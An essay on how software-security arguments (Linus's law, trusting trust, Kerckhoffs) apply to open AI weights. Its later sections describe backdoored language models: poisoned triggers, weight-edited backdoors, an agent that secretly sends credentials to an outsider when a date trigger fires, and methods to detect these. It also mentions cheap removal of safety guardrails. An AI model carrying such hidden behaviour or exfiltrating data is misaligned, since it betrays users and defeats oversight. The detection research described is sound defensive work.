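# Linus's Law, Trusting Trust and Security Through Obscurity Applied to AI Model Weights

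## Source code, compiled programs and model weights

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, and others keep them on their own servers. In the debate over which practice is safer, people on both sides borrow three arguments from software security. Linus's law is the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that if enough people look at a program, every bug will be easy for someone to find and fix. The trusting-trust argument, from a lecture Ken Thompson published in 1984, is that reading a program's source code cannot prove the program safe, because a compromised build tool can add a flaw that the source does not contain. The argument against security through obscurity is the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except a secret key.

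All three arguments concern systems that people designed and that others can study. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that nobody wrote. How much of each argument applies to that file depends especially on whether outsiders can read, change and rebuild it.

### From source code to weights

Programmers write software as source code, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as human-readable instructions in a programming language. A processor cannot run this text directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, a file of numbers. Each short group of numbers encodes one elementary operation, such as adding two values or jumping to another place in the program. The resulting file is called a compiled program, or binary.

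Suppose a company runs a program that answers customers' questions, and an employee has rigged it to answer falsely whenever a question contains the phrase "blue heron". This is a backdoor, a deliberately planted hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker knows. That condition, here the phrase, is called the trigger. In source code, the backdoor needs a line like "if the question contains 'blue heron', answer falsely", and a colleague who reads that line will see what it does.

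Now let the company replace the program with a language model, which is a neural network. The network turns the question into a list of numbers and passes them through many layers of simple units. A typical unit computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the numbers coming in, f is a fixed function, and the w's and b are numbers that training has set. Those trained numbers are the model's weights. Prelude 9B, a fairly small model that a European consortium released in December 2026, has about nine billion of them, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026).

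Training starts from more or less random weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures the error L in its output, and nudges every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model (the base model), usually on far fewer examples.

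An attacker can put the "blue heron" backdoor into a model without writing an "if" line, by slipping examples into the training data in which questions containing the phrase receive false answers. Researchers call this method poisoning. Training then adjusts the weights until the model also gives false answers to questions containing the phrase, while it still answers every other question normally.

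An outsider's chance of noticing the backdoor depends partly on access. A tester with black-box access can only send the model inputs and see its outputs, so they will catch the backdoor only if they happen to type the phrase. Even then the cause may be unclear, because a closed service can run other software around the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes closed models as hidden procedures that may involve pre-processing, post-processing and more than one language model. An investigator with white-box access can also see the weights and the network's internal activity. They can record what every unit does while the model processes "blue heron", but they still have to think of trying those words.

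### The dispute over what counts as source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, requires source code to be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Much of the argument about weights is over how to apply that phrase.

Mo Zhou, a developer of the Debian operating system, argued in an April 2025 proposal that weights resemble a compiled program. The proposal, published in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), says that models released without their training data or training program would fail Debian's free software guidelines. The rationale that Debian published with it compares training a model to compiling the text editor Emacs. Training software turns training data into a model, much as a compiler turns the file emacs.c into a binary. The data is therefore the source code, and the model is the binary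 that users receive when the developer withholds the source. The security expert Bruce Schneier takes the same view in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), arguing that data is how a neural network "gets programmed".

The opposing case starts from how developers improve published models. The software company Red Hat observes that they now make most improvements by modifying the weights, typically through fine-tuning, without access to the original training data. Red Hat also doubts that training data can serve as source code, because any single item has only a tenuous connection to the model's behaviour. A training set has no equivalent of the line of code a programmer edits to change what a program does. The Open Source Initiative agrees that data is not source code. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, it grants that training data matters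 for studying a model, but argues that researchers do not necessarily use it when they modify one.

So weights pass part of the test, and how much of it depends on which modifications count. The Debian rationale lists several that it considers impossible for anyone who has only the weights, including changing the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), the length of text the model can take in, and the architecture. That list is somewhat too long, since outside developers have added vocabulary to open-weight models and lengthened their context by training them further on their own text. A contributor to the OSI forum thread *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?* understates what fine-tuning can do by comparing it to tweaking the settings in a browser. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, report that a determined person can strip the safety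 guardrails from an open model for less than $200.

Nobel and colleagues also make the better argument for likening weights to compiled programs. They argue that a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to build its much-improved successor, Llama 3, because the weights alone allow only tinkering. Developers seem to prefer the weights for adjusting a model, and the data and code for making the next one.

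The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Open Source AI Definition* lists four parts in the preferred form for modifying an AI system: the software that prepared the data, the software that trained the model, the resulting weights, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Weights published on their own must also come with the code that produced them and information about the data. Red Hat requires only openly licensed weights and open source software components. Schneier and OSI disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. Both accept that some models depend on data that can't be released, such as medical records, but OSI allows these models to be called open source, while Schneier would call them "open weights".

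Someone can reject the word "source" and still want the training data to be available. Kooyman and Siewicz, in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, find no equivalent of source code for the non-software parts of a machine-learning system, but they still hold that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain from scratch. Debian never voted on the proposal because Zhou withdrew it in May 2025, judging the community underprepared.

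### Reading, changing, rebuilding

The label matters less for security than what a person can do with the file. A compiled program takes a lot of work to read, but its meaning is exact. The processor's manual defines every instruction, so a disassembler can translate the numbers one for one into named operations. Compilation removes the programmer's comments and usually most of the names, but the "blue heron" backdoor remains a distinct group of instructions that compare the question with a stored phrase and, on a match, jump to the code for false answers. An analyst who finds those instructions can state precisely what they do.

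No such translation exists for weights. A contributor to another OSI forum thread, *Training data access*, rejects the comparison with binaries partly because a model's mathematical operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows what data went into it. That is correct, and anyone with the weights can follow every multiplication. But the multiplications are much the same for a harmless question as for one that contains "blue heron". Only the sizes of the numbers passing through differ, and training may have spread the weights responsible for that difference over much of the network. No manual gives the meaning of a weight of −0.37. Researchers can work out what some parts of a network do, but they have no procedure for turning a whole weight file into statements with exact meanings.

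Adding a substantial new feature to a compiled program without its source is laborious, while adding a new behaviour to a model is routine. Nobel and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning a model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. The engineer need not know which weights matter, because training finds them. Removing one particular behaviour is easier in a binary. Once an analyst has found the jump, overwriting a few bytes disables the "blue heron" backdoor without changing the rest of the program.

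Zhou turned this into a challenge in the withdrawal message, *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025). Zhou planned to plant a backdoor in a toy network using a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and then see how people who regard the matrices as the preferred form would fix the network by modifying them. The challenge looks decisive against editing numbers by hand. A defender of weights would presumably use fine-tuning instead, and experiments would have to show whether that removes a backdoor. The Debian rationale raises a related difficulty about repairs from the developer. A reviewer can read a patch to source code line by line, whereas a model update arrives as a mass of altered numbers or a whole new file.

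The comparison with a compiled program holds best for rebuilding, since nobody can rerun a build from the binary alone or a training process from the weights alone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts independent scrutiny among the benefits of open weights, but acknowledges that fully reproducing training also requires the datasets and training code.

Even with the data and code, training a model differs from compiling a program. OSI points out that anyone can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from its source, while even the creators of a large model struggle to repeat its training. It also notes that compilers are standardised and training code is not, which is why its AI definition requires the training code although its software definition never required the compiler. Training is also expensive, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading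 model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

People disagree about what should count as a rebuild. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, replied to Schneier in the comments under the post, quoting the definition's requirement of enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The Debian rationale rejects such substitutes. It argues that somebody who gathers different data and writes new training software has made a new work that mimics the old one. The new model would be good enough for many purposes, but it could be useless for finding a backdoor. A model trained on clean replacement data would not have been trained on the "blue heron" examples, so its good behaviour would reveal nothing about the original.

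### Open-weight and fully open models

News reports often use "open source" for two different kinds of release. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A fully open model comes with all three. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, lists Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi as open-weight. Lambert's examples of fully open models include Pythia, from EleutherAI, and Olmo, from the research institute Ai2. A developer can publish all three components and still restrict their use through a licence, as the BigScience project did with its model BLOOM.

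An open-weight release gives outsiders white-box access and lets them fine-tune the model, but they can read the weights only as arithmetic and cannot rebuild the model. A fully open release adds the materials for rebuilding it. The weights are no more legible, but people can read the training data, which is largely ordinary text, and the training code, which is ordinary source code. An investigator with some reason to suspect "blue heron" could search the training text for it.

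Researchers already use fully open models in this way for other purposes. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study that used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Another team used infini-gram, Ai2's engine for searching very large bodies of text, to study how models reason about drug names. Neither study could have been done with open weights alone.

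Such releases remain uncommon among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe OSI's definition requires. Other releases fall between the two categories, and observers sometimes disagree about how to classify them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, cites Nvidia's Nemotron as genuinely open source. Lambert, who helped build Olmo, considers Nemotron an intermediate case because Nvidia releases a good amount of the data but not all of it.

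Developers continue to release models with more than just their weights. IFM, an institute in Abu Dhabi, released six models with training data and code in September 2026 (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). In December, a consortium released Prelude 9B with its weights, code, training logs, earlier checkpoints and the data for the main phase of training. GeekRadar noted that the consortium was still preparing the data from the final phase for publication. Until that data is published, anyone checking Prelude's training text for a planted phrase can search only the main phase.

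## What Linus's law says and how it has held up in software

Publishing a program, or a model with its training data, lets outsiders look for its flaws, and Linus's law is the best-known argument that they will find them. Raymond (1997), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, compared two ways of writing software. In the cathedral, a small group works for months between releases. In the bazaar, which Raymond modelled on Linus Torvalds's Linux project, developers release unfinished versions constantly and let anyone send in corrections. Raymond thought the bazaar worked because of Linus's law, which he stated as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

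### Raymond's claim and what it depends on

Raymond also gave a longer version of the law in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, writing that with enough beta-testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". This version is more cautious than the slogan because it replaces "all bugs" with "almost every problem", which matters for security because an attacker may need only one bug. It is also more ambitious, because it covers fixing problems as well as finding them. Torvalds objected to an earlier wording because the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands and fixes it, and he considered finding it the bigger challenge.

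The software engineer Fred Brooks had warned that adding programmers to a project adds coordination work, since n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Raymond argued that debugging mostly avoids this problem because each debugger has to communicate with a coordinating developer but hardly at all with the other debuggers. Thomas (2003), in *Open wide*, reported on a mathematical model in which releasing early and often was the quickest route to bug-free code. Raymond's main evidence was Linux itself. He wrote that if the law were false, a system so complex and changed by so many people should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That is fairly weak evidence, because a few skilled maintainers who decide which changes to accept could also explain why Linux held together.

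For the law to make software secure, five things have to be true:

- People outside the project may look at the code.
- They can understand what they see.
- Enough competent people do look, independently of one another.
- Those who find a problem report it, and somebody can see how to fix it.
- The fix reaches the people who use the software.

Raymond's wording leaves out the last of these, perhaps because his co-developers were constantly installing new versions of Linux anyway. An open source licence guarantees only that people are allowed to read the source code.

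Raymond's "eyeballs" include people who only run the program. He quotes Brooks's remark that more users find more bugs, and explains that this happens because users stress a program in many different ways. This works well for bugs that disrupt ordinary use, such as one that ruins a print job. But a security flaw may be triggered only by an input that no honest user would send, so millions of people can use a program without finding it.

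### How many readers are enough

Suppose n people read a program independently, and each has probability p of noticing a particular bug. The chance that one reader misses it is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and

P(at least one reader finds the bug) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, the chance that at least one reader finds the bug is about 95%. As Raymond claimed, the crowd is very likely to catch a bug that each reader is very likely to miss. With p = 0.000001, the same 300 readers have about a 0.03% chance, and reaching 95% would take roughly three million readers. Whether a crowd is "enough" therefore depends on how hard the bug is to see, which nobody knows before finding it.

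Readers also differ. If reader i has their own probability pᵢ, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and a single well-matched person can matter more than everyone else. Add one specialist with p = 0.5 to the 300 readers who had almost no chance, and the total jumps from 0.03% to about 50%. This is the better version of Raymond's argument. He did not think that a crowd makes a deep bug easier for any one person. More people, with more varied tools and habits, make it likelier that the bug is shallow to one of them.

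The calculation fails when readers share a blind spot. Perhaps they all learned from the same textbooks, or all skip the same dull file because they trust whoever wrote it. Let c be the probability that the bug lies where none of them would notice it. Then

P = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

which can never exceed 1 − c, however large n becomes. If c is 0.3, the 300 readers with p = 0.01 find the bug about 67% of the time, and a million readers like them would find it 70% of the time. Past a certain point a project gains more from one reader who works differently than from another thousand who work the same way. (Attackers can read too, and the formula holds for them as well, which is where the argument that openness helps both sides equally begins.)

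### The record before AI auditing

In his 2003 book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*, Robert Glass called Linus's law a fallacy. He argued that research on code review had found that the number of useful reviewers levels off at between two and four, after which each extra reviewer finds far fewer new bugs. The formula gives the same pattern when p is high. If every reviewer catches half of the bugs, the first finds 50% of them, the second adds 25%, the third 12.5% and the fourth about 6%. Glass has a good argument against adding a tenth careful reviewer to find ordinary mistakes. His argument is weaker against Raymond's claim about the rare bug that only an unusual reader will spot, since studies of small review teams could hardly have observed that.

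Both men assumed that somebody reads the code. OpenSSL, an open source library that a large share of websites use to encrypt their connections, had very few readers. At the end of 2011 the project accepted a feature that lets one computer send another a short message and ask for it back. The sender also states the message's length, and the new code did not check that the stated length was correct. A server that received a few bytes labelled as 64,000 would return those bytes along with whatever lay next to them in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. This flaw, known as Heartbleed, remained in the published code for more than two years.

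Heartbleed does not seem to have been a deep bug. Neel Mehta of Google found it while reading the code line by line, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time. The fix was essentially a length check. But OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. After the disclosure in April 2014, the Linux Foundation collected money from large technology companies to pay for more developers. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said of that year's serious open source flaws that "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

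Raymond defended the law in the same way. The defence fits the facts of Heartbleed, but if every failure shows only that there were too few eyeballs, the law cannot be used to predict anything until someone specifies in advance how many are enough. The discovery also did not protect everyone. Almost three years later, the search engine Shodan still counted about 200,000 vulnerable services on the internet.

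*The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (Amit and Feitelson, 2020) provides the most direct statistical support for the law. Amit and Feitelson measured the share of a project's commits (saved changes to the code) that fix bugs. They then compared the most popular projects of six organisations with high standards to the same organisations' other projects, judging popularity by users' stars on the hosting site GitHub. Bug fixes made up 32% of commits in Google's eight popular projects and 25% in its 66 less popular ones, a relative difference of 27%. The popular projects also had a higher share at the other five organisations, by between 12% (Facebook) and 44% (Apache). Google is unlikely to write worse code for its most important projects, so Amit and Feitelson conclude that popular projects attract people who find more of the bugs.

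That is a reasonable reading, but the measure can't confirm it. Everywhere else, the paper treats a high share of bug fixes as a sign of poor quality. Popular projects may simply have more bugs to fix, because they are bigger or their users demand features faster. The measure also counts the bugs that were fixed, not the ones that remain. It doesn't separate security flaws from other bugs, or bugs found by reading the code from bugs found by using the software. Some of the comparisons are tiny, with three Kubernetes projects on each side. Every project compared is open, so the results don't show how open code compares with closed code.

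Another result in the paper fits Linus's law less well. When a project's core developers left, the share of bug fixes fell by five percentage points. Amit and Feitelson doubt that the code had suddenly improved, and suspect that the remaining people were finding fewer of its bugs. If so, much of the bug-finding depends on a few core developers.

In a 2009 study, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams examined security flaws in Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a known vulnerability than files that fewer had changed. This does not show that extra readers do harm, because people who change code can also break it, and complicated files probably attract more developers to begin with. But it is a reason not to use the number of contributors to a project as a measure of how many people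 are checking it.

Unlike Heartbleed, which was an accident, the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, was deliberate, and its author worked to make p as small as possible. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful changes since 2021 and gradually become a maintainer alongside Lasse Collin, who looked after the project unpaid and had written publicly about his poor health. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain Linux servers. The malicious code was hidden in what looked like binary test files, which nobody could usefully read. The instruction that activated it during the build was only in the packaged release, not the public repository. Someone who read every line of source in the repository would have missed that step, much as they would miss Thompson's compiler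 attack.

No reviewer caught the backdoor in xz-utils. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was running performance tests on a development version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz-utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor had reached most stable Linux distributions. Advocates of openness can fairly point out that Freund was an outsider and that having the source helped him work out the cause. He was also close to the kind of beta-tester Raymond had in mind. But he said the discovery took a lot of coincidences, and he might well have missed a slightly faster backdoor.

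### AI models as readers

Reviewing code used to take hours of skilled work that few people would do for free. AI models have greatly reduced that work, and they have found flaws in code that careful people had already checked. The Hacker News (2026) lists one such flaw, a 23-year-old memory flaw in the kernel of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their own code.

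The most serious case so far concerns PHP, the open source language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found partly with an OpenAI model (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). Both arose from the way PHP cleans up after a fatal error, such as running out of memory. PHP could leave corrupted internal data in place and later treat it as valid, and under the right conditions a stranger could use this to take over the server. Anyone could have read the code, but according to *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), the underlying flaws had existed for decades, and at least one affected every version released in the previous ten years.

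The memory flaw also bears on Raymond's claim that a fix will be obvious to someone. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) describes how the fix was delayed. In 2024 the firm Quarkslab carried out the first outside audit of PHP in years, and a developer fixing one of its findings noticed early signs of the problem. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software, giving attackers a new way to take servers down, or requiring changes to many extensions maintained by others. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could exploit the problem. As a result, the work stalled and restarted for months, which the PHP Foundation calls a structural failure. Torvalds had thought finding a problem was the bigger challenge, but in this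 case the work stalled after the problem had been found.

The flaw became a higher priority once researchers used AI to prove that it was dangerous. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to take over servers through the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day. Wiz, another security company, reported further attacks later that month. Tzadik and colleagues at Wiz say that building an exploit took a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could practically manage, and that with frontier models they adapted working exploits to several applications within hours. Someone reading the code may notice untidy error handling without realising that it offers a way into the server. AI models can now help people recognise that danger as well as search for flaws.

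AI raises p for difficult bugs and makes n easier to increase, but it does much less for independence. A thousand people who run the same model over the same code are closer to one reader checking it repeatedly than to a thousand different readers. Repeated runs help only with bugs that the model sometimes catches. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, lists duplicate reports as one of the burdens on the project, because more than one person runs the same tools. Projects would probably benefit more from having people and several unrelated models check their code than from counting reports.

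Meanwhile, the burden has shifted to the people who receive the reports. Stenberg describes an early flood of AI-generated reports about functions and crashes that did not exist, and curl ended its rewards for bug reports in February 2026. The reports have since become good, which makes them slower to handle. Each takes hours or days to assess, and few include a fix. Between July and late October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors, one of whom reads every report before anyone gives a verdict.

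Richer organisations have the same trouble. Google paused its rewards for flaws in open source software because its staff could not keep up with automated reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which poor AI reports hit large projects hardest and the maintainers of those projects ranked burnout as their top concern. A project's popularity, which was supposed to bring more reviewers, now also brings more poor reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a programme that pairs AI audits with human engineers, acknowledges that discovery alone does not protect users. Calif's PHP audit was part of that programme.

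Stenberg says that bugs in curl are usually quick to fix once someone confirms them, but PHP's memory flaw took several people working full time, eventually through weekends. Whether a fix is obvious seems to depend on how much other software relies on the faulty part's current behavior.

Getting the fix to users was harder still. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out, and that on release day operators were still working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the new version. Greig (2026) notes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution. Tzadik and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that the patch removed every variant of the problem. PHP's developers fixed seven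 more critical flaws in November, and Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of them came from an incomplete October fix. Some distributors are speeding up in response. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates because AI finds so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

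### Proofs instead of readers

However many readers a program has, they can only report the bugs they notice. In formal verification, someone states a property in precise mathematical terms, writes a proof that the program has it, and uses a small, trusted proof checker to check every step. The proof covers every input within its stated scope, including those no reader would think of. The obstacle has been time, since such proofs used to take experts years.

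AI has sharply reduced the cost of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open source software with random inputs to find crashes. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), but a proof checker verifies them, so people don't have to read them. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years in code that Google's automated tests already covered.

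For the properties they cover, these proofs make it unnecessary to know how many people reviewed the code. Anthropic and Theorem also worked on the compiled code, so the result does not depend on trusting the compiler. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply only to 239 test programs that call the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They would not cover a flaw in library code that none of those programs reaches.

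The choice of property limits the result more than the size of the input does. Claude proved that the programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Such a proof would rule out a bug like Heartbleed wherever it applied, but not the "blue heron" backdoor, because a program can give a customer a false answer and still finish normally. To rule out that backdoor, somebody would first have to define a correct answer to every possible question, precisely enough for a proof checker to use.

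## Can outsiders find hidden behaviour in open weights?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case that Linus's law applies to AI models. In an open letter released with the open-weight model Llama 3.1 in July 2024, he compared open models to Linux and argued that they should be safer than closed ones because more people can scrutinise them. He made this argument about unintentional harm. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened, but in 2026 the company released another open-weight model.

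In a post about that release, Marcus argues that outsiders cannot investigate weights nearly as thoroughly as source code. A commenter went further, writing that weights "cannot be verified at all, however many people gaze" at them. On this view, p in the earlier formula is zero.

An open-weight release meets the first condition of Linus's law, because anyone may inspect the weights. The method of inspection affects whether people can understand what they see and whether enough of them try. An investigator can test the model's behaviour by sending it prompts, study its internal activity while it answers, or analyse the weight file without running the model. Users of a closed model can only test its behaviour.

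### Testing behaviour

The earlier formula for readers also works for prompts. If a fraction q of the prompts people try would trigger some unwanted behaviour, the chance that N independent prompts reveal it is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If a model invents a legal citation in one answer out of a thousand, 5,000 prompts have a more than 99% chance of exposing the problem. Ordinary users together send far more prompts than that, so they are good at finding accidental flaws like this one, which is roughly what Zuckerberg claimed.

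Whoever plants a backdoor chooses q. A small language model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows roughly six billion billion sequences of four tokens. A tester trying a million sequences per second would need about 200,000 years to try them all. That figure overstates the difficulty, because most of the sequences are gibberish that nobody would choose, and a tester may not need the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

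But a careful attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, and a trigger need not be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

Testers can also activate the trigger without noticing anything wrong. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent, a model that acts through software tools, that gave the user the same answer with and without the trigger. When the system date was in 2026, however, the agent also made a tool call that sent login credentials to an outsider. A tester who checked only the answers would have missed this, so the paper's defences inspect the tool calls.

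Testers who have the weights can hold them fixed and use the same calculus as in training to adjust the prompt, step by step, towards one that produces a suspicious answer. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest held in 2023, tested this method. The organisers planted triggers in language models and told entrants which outputs the triggers produced, so entrants only had to find the trigger phrases. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that this kind of search recovered about 16% of the planted triggers (a recall of about 0.16) on a model called Pythia. Randomly sampled sentences did about as well. A real investigator would have a harder task than the entrants, because they would not be told the bad outputs in advance.

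Microsoft's researchers got much better results by exploiting the fact that models memorise some of the examples used to poison them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Blake Bullwinkel, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, presents a scanner that samples text from the suspect model under hundreds of different settings, collects fragments that keep recurring, and tests each one as a possible trigger. A fragment scores highly if it changes the model's outputs in a characteristic way and draws an unusual share of the network's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of the others. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the work as a foundation for screening open-weight models in bulk.

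A scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the scanner did not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance. This is probably the best published result for a practical tool, but 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

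The scanner also works best on fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its starting assumption on a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning, in this case an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it.

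The assumption can fail for fixed phrases too, if the attacker edits the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) ran a simplified version of the memory test on one model of each kind. The poisoned model leaked its planted output in 31 of 39 samples, but never its trigger. The edited model leaked neither in any of its 39 samples. This compares only two models, but the reason for the difference seems general: a model that never trained on poisoned text has none to memorise.

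### What a neuron's job reveals

Many specialists half believed that weights cannot be verified. Researchers in interpretability, who try to work out how networks compute their answers, had found neurons (the simple units of a network) that responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron, which is called superposition. If so, a neuron has no single meaning, and researchers must first train a second network to untangle the original.

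Nick Cammarata, who helped to establish that view and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected it in October 2026. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Neurons in language models can seem to respond to unrelated things for a similar reason. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came during training to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

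Cammarata's figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

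A month later, Anthropic published partial support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

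*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because it is much easier to say what a neuron is for than to explain how it combines with the others to produce an answer. The neuron studies seem to refute the claim that weights contain nothing a person can read, but they are far from showing that someone who reads them would find a backdoor.

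One obstacle is that researchers usually describe a neuron based on the inputs they happened to run. A neuron may look like a water-bird detector because it fired on sentences about herons and egrets, when nobody tested its effect on customers' questions about blue herons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) measures new findings against the field's original hope of anticipating behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description can accurately predict a neuron's activity on ordinary text and still omit the case where hidden behaviour appears.

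Neurons also act together. Let a equal 1 when a question mentions the colour blue and b equal 1 when it mentions a heron, and let both be 0 otherwise. A later neuron that computes

r = max(0, a + b − 1.5)

responds only when both are present. The descriptions of a and b are correct and harmless, and an investigator has to look at r, and at whatever r influences, to see the danger. A layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 50 million pairs, before anyone considers larger groups.

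Larger models have more to inspect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The test takes its error tolerance from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, which argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Sparse activity makes each step easier to follow, but a large model still has far more active neurons than a person could check by hand.

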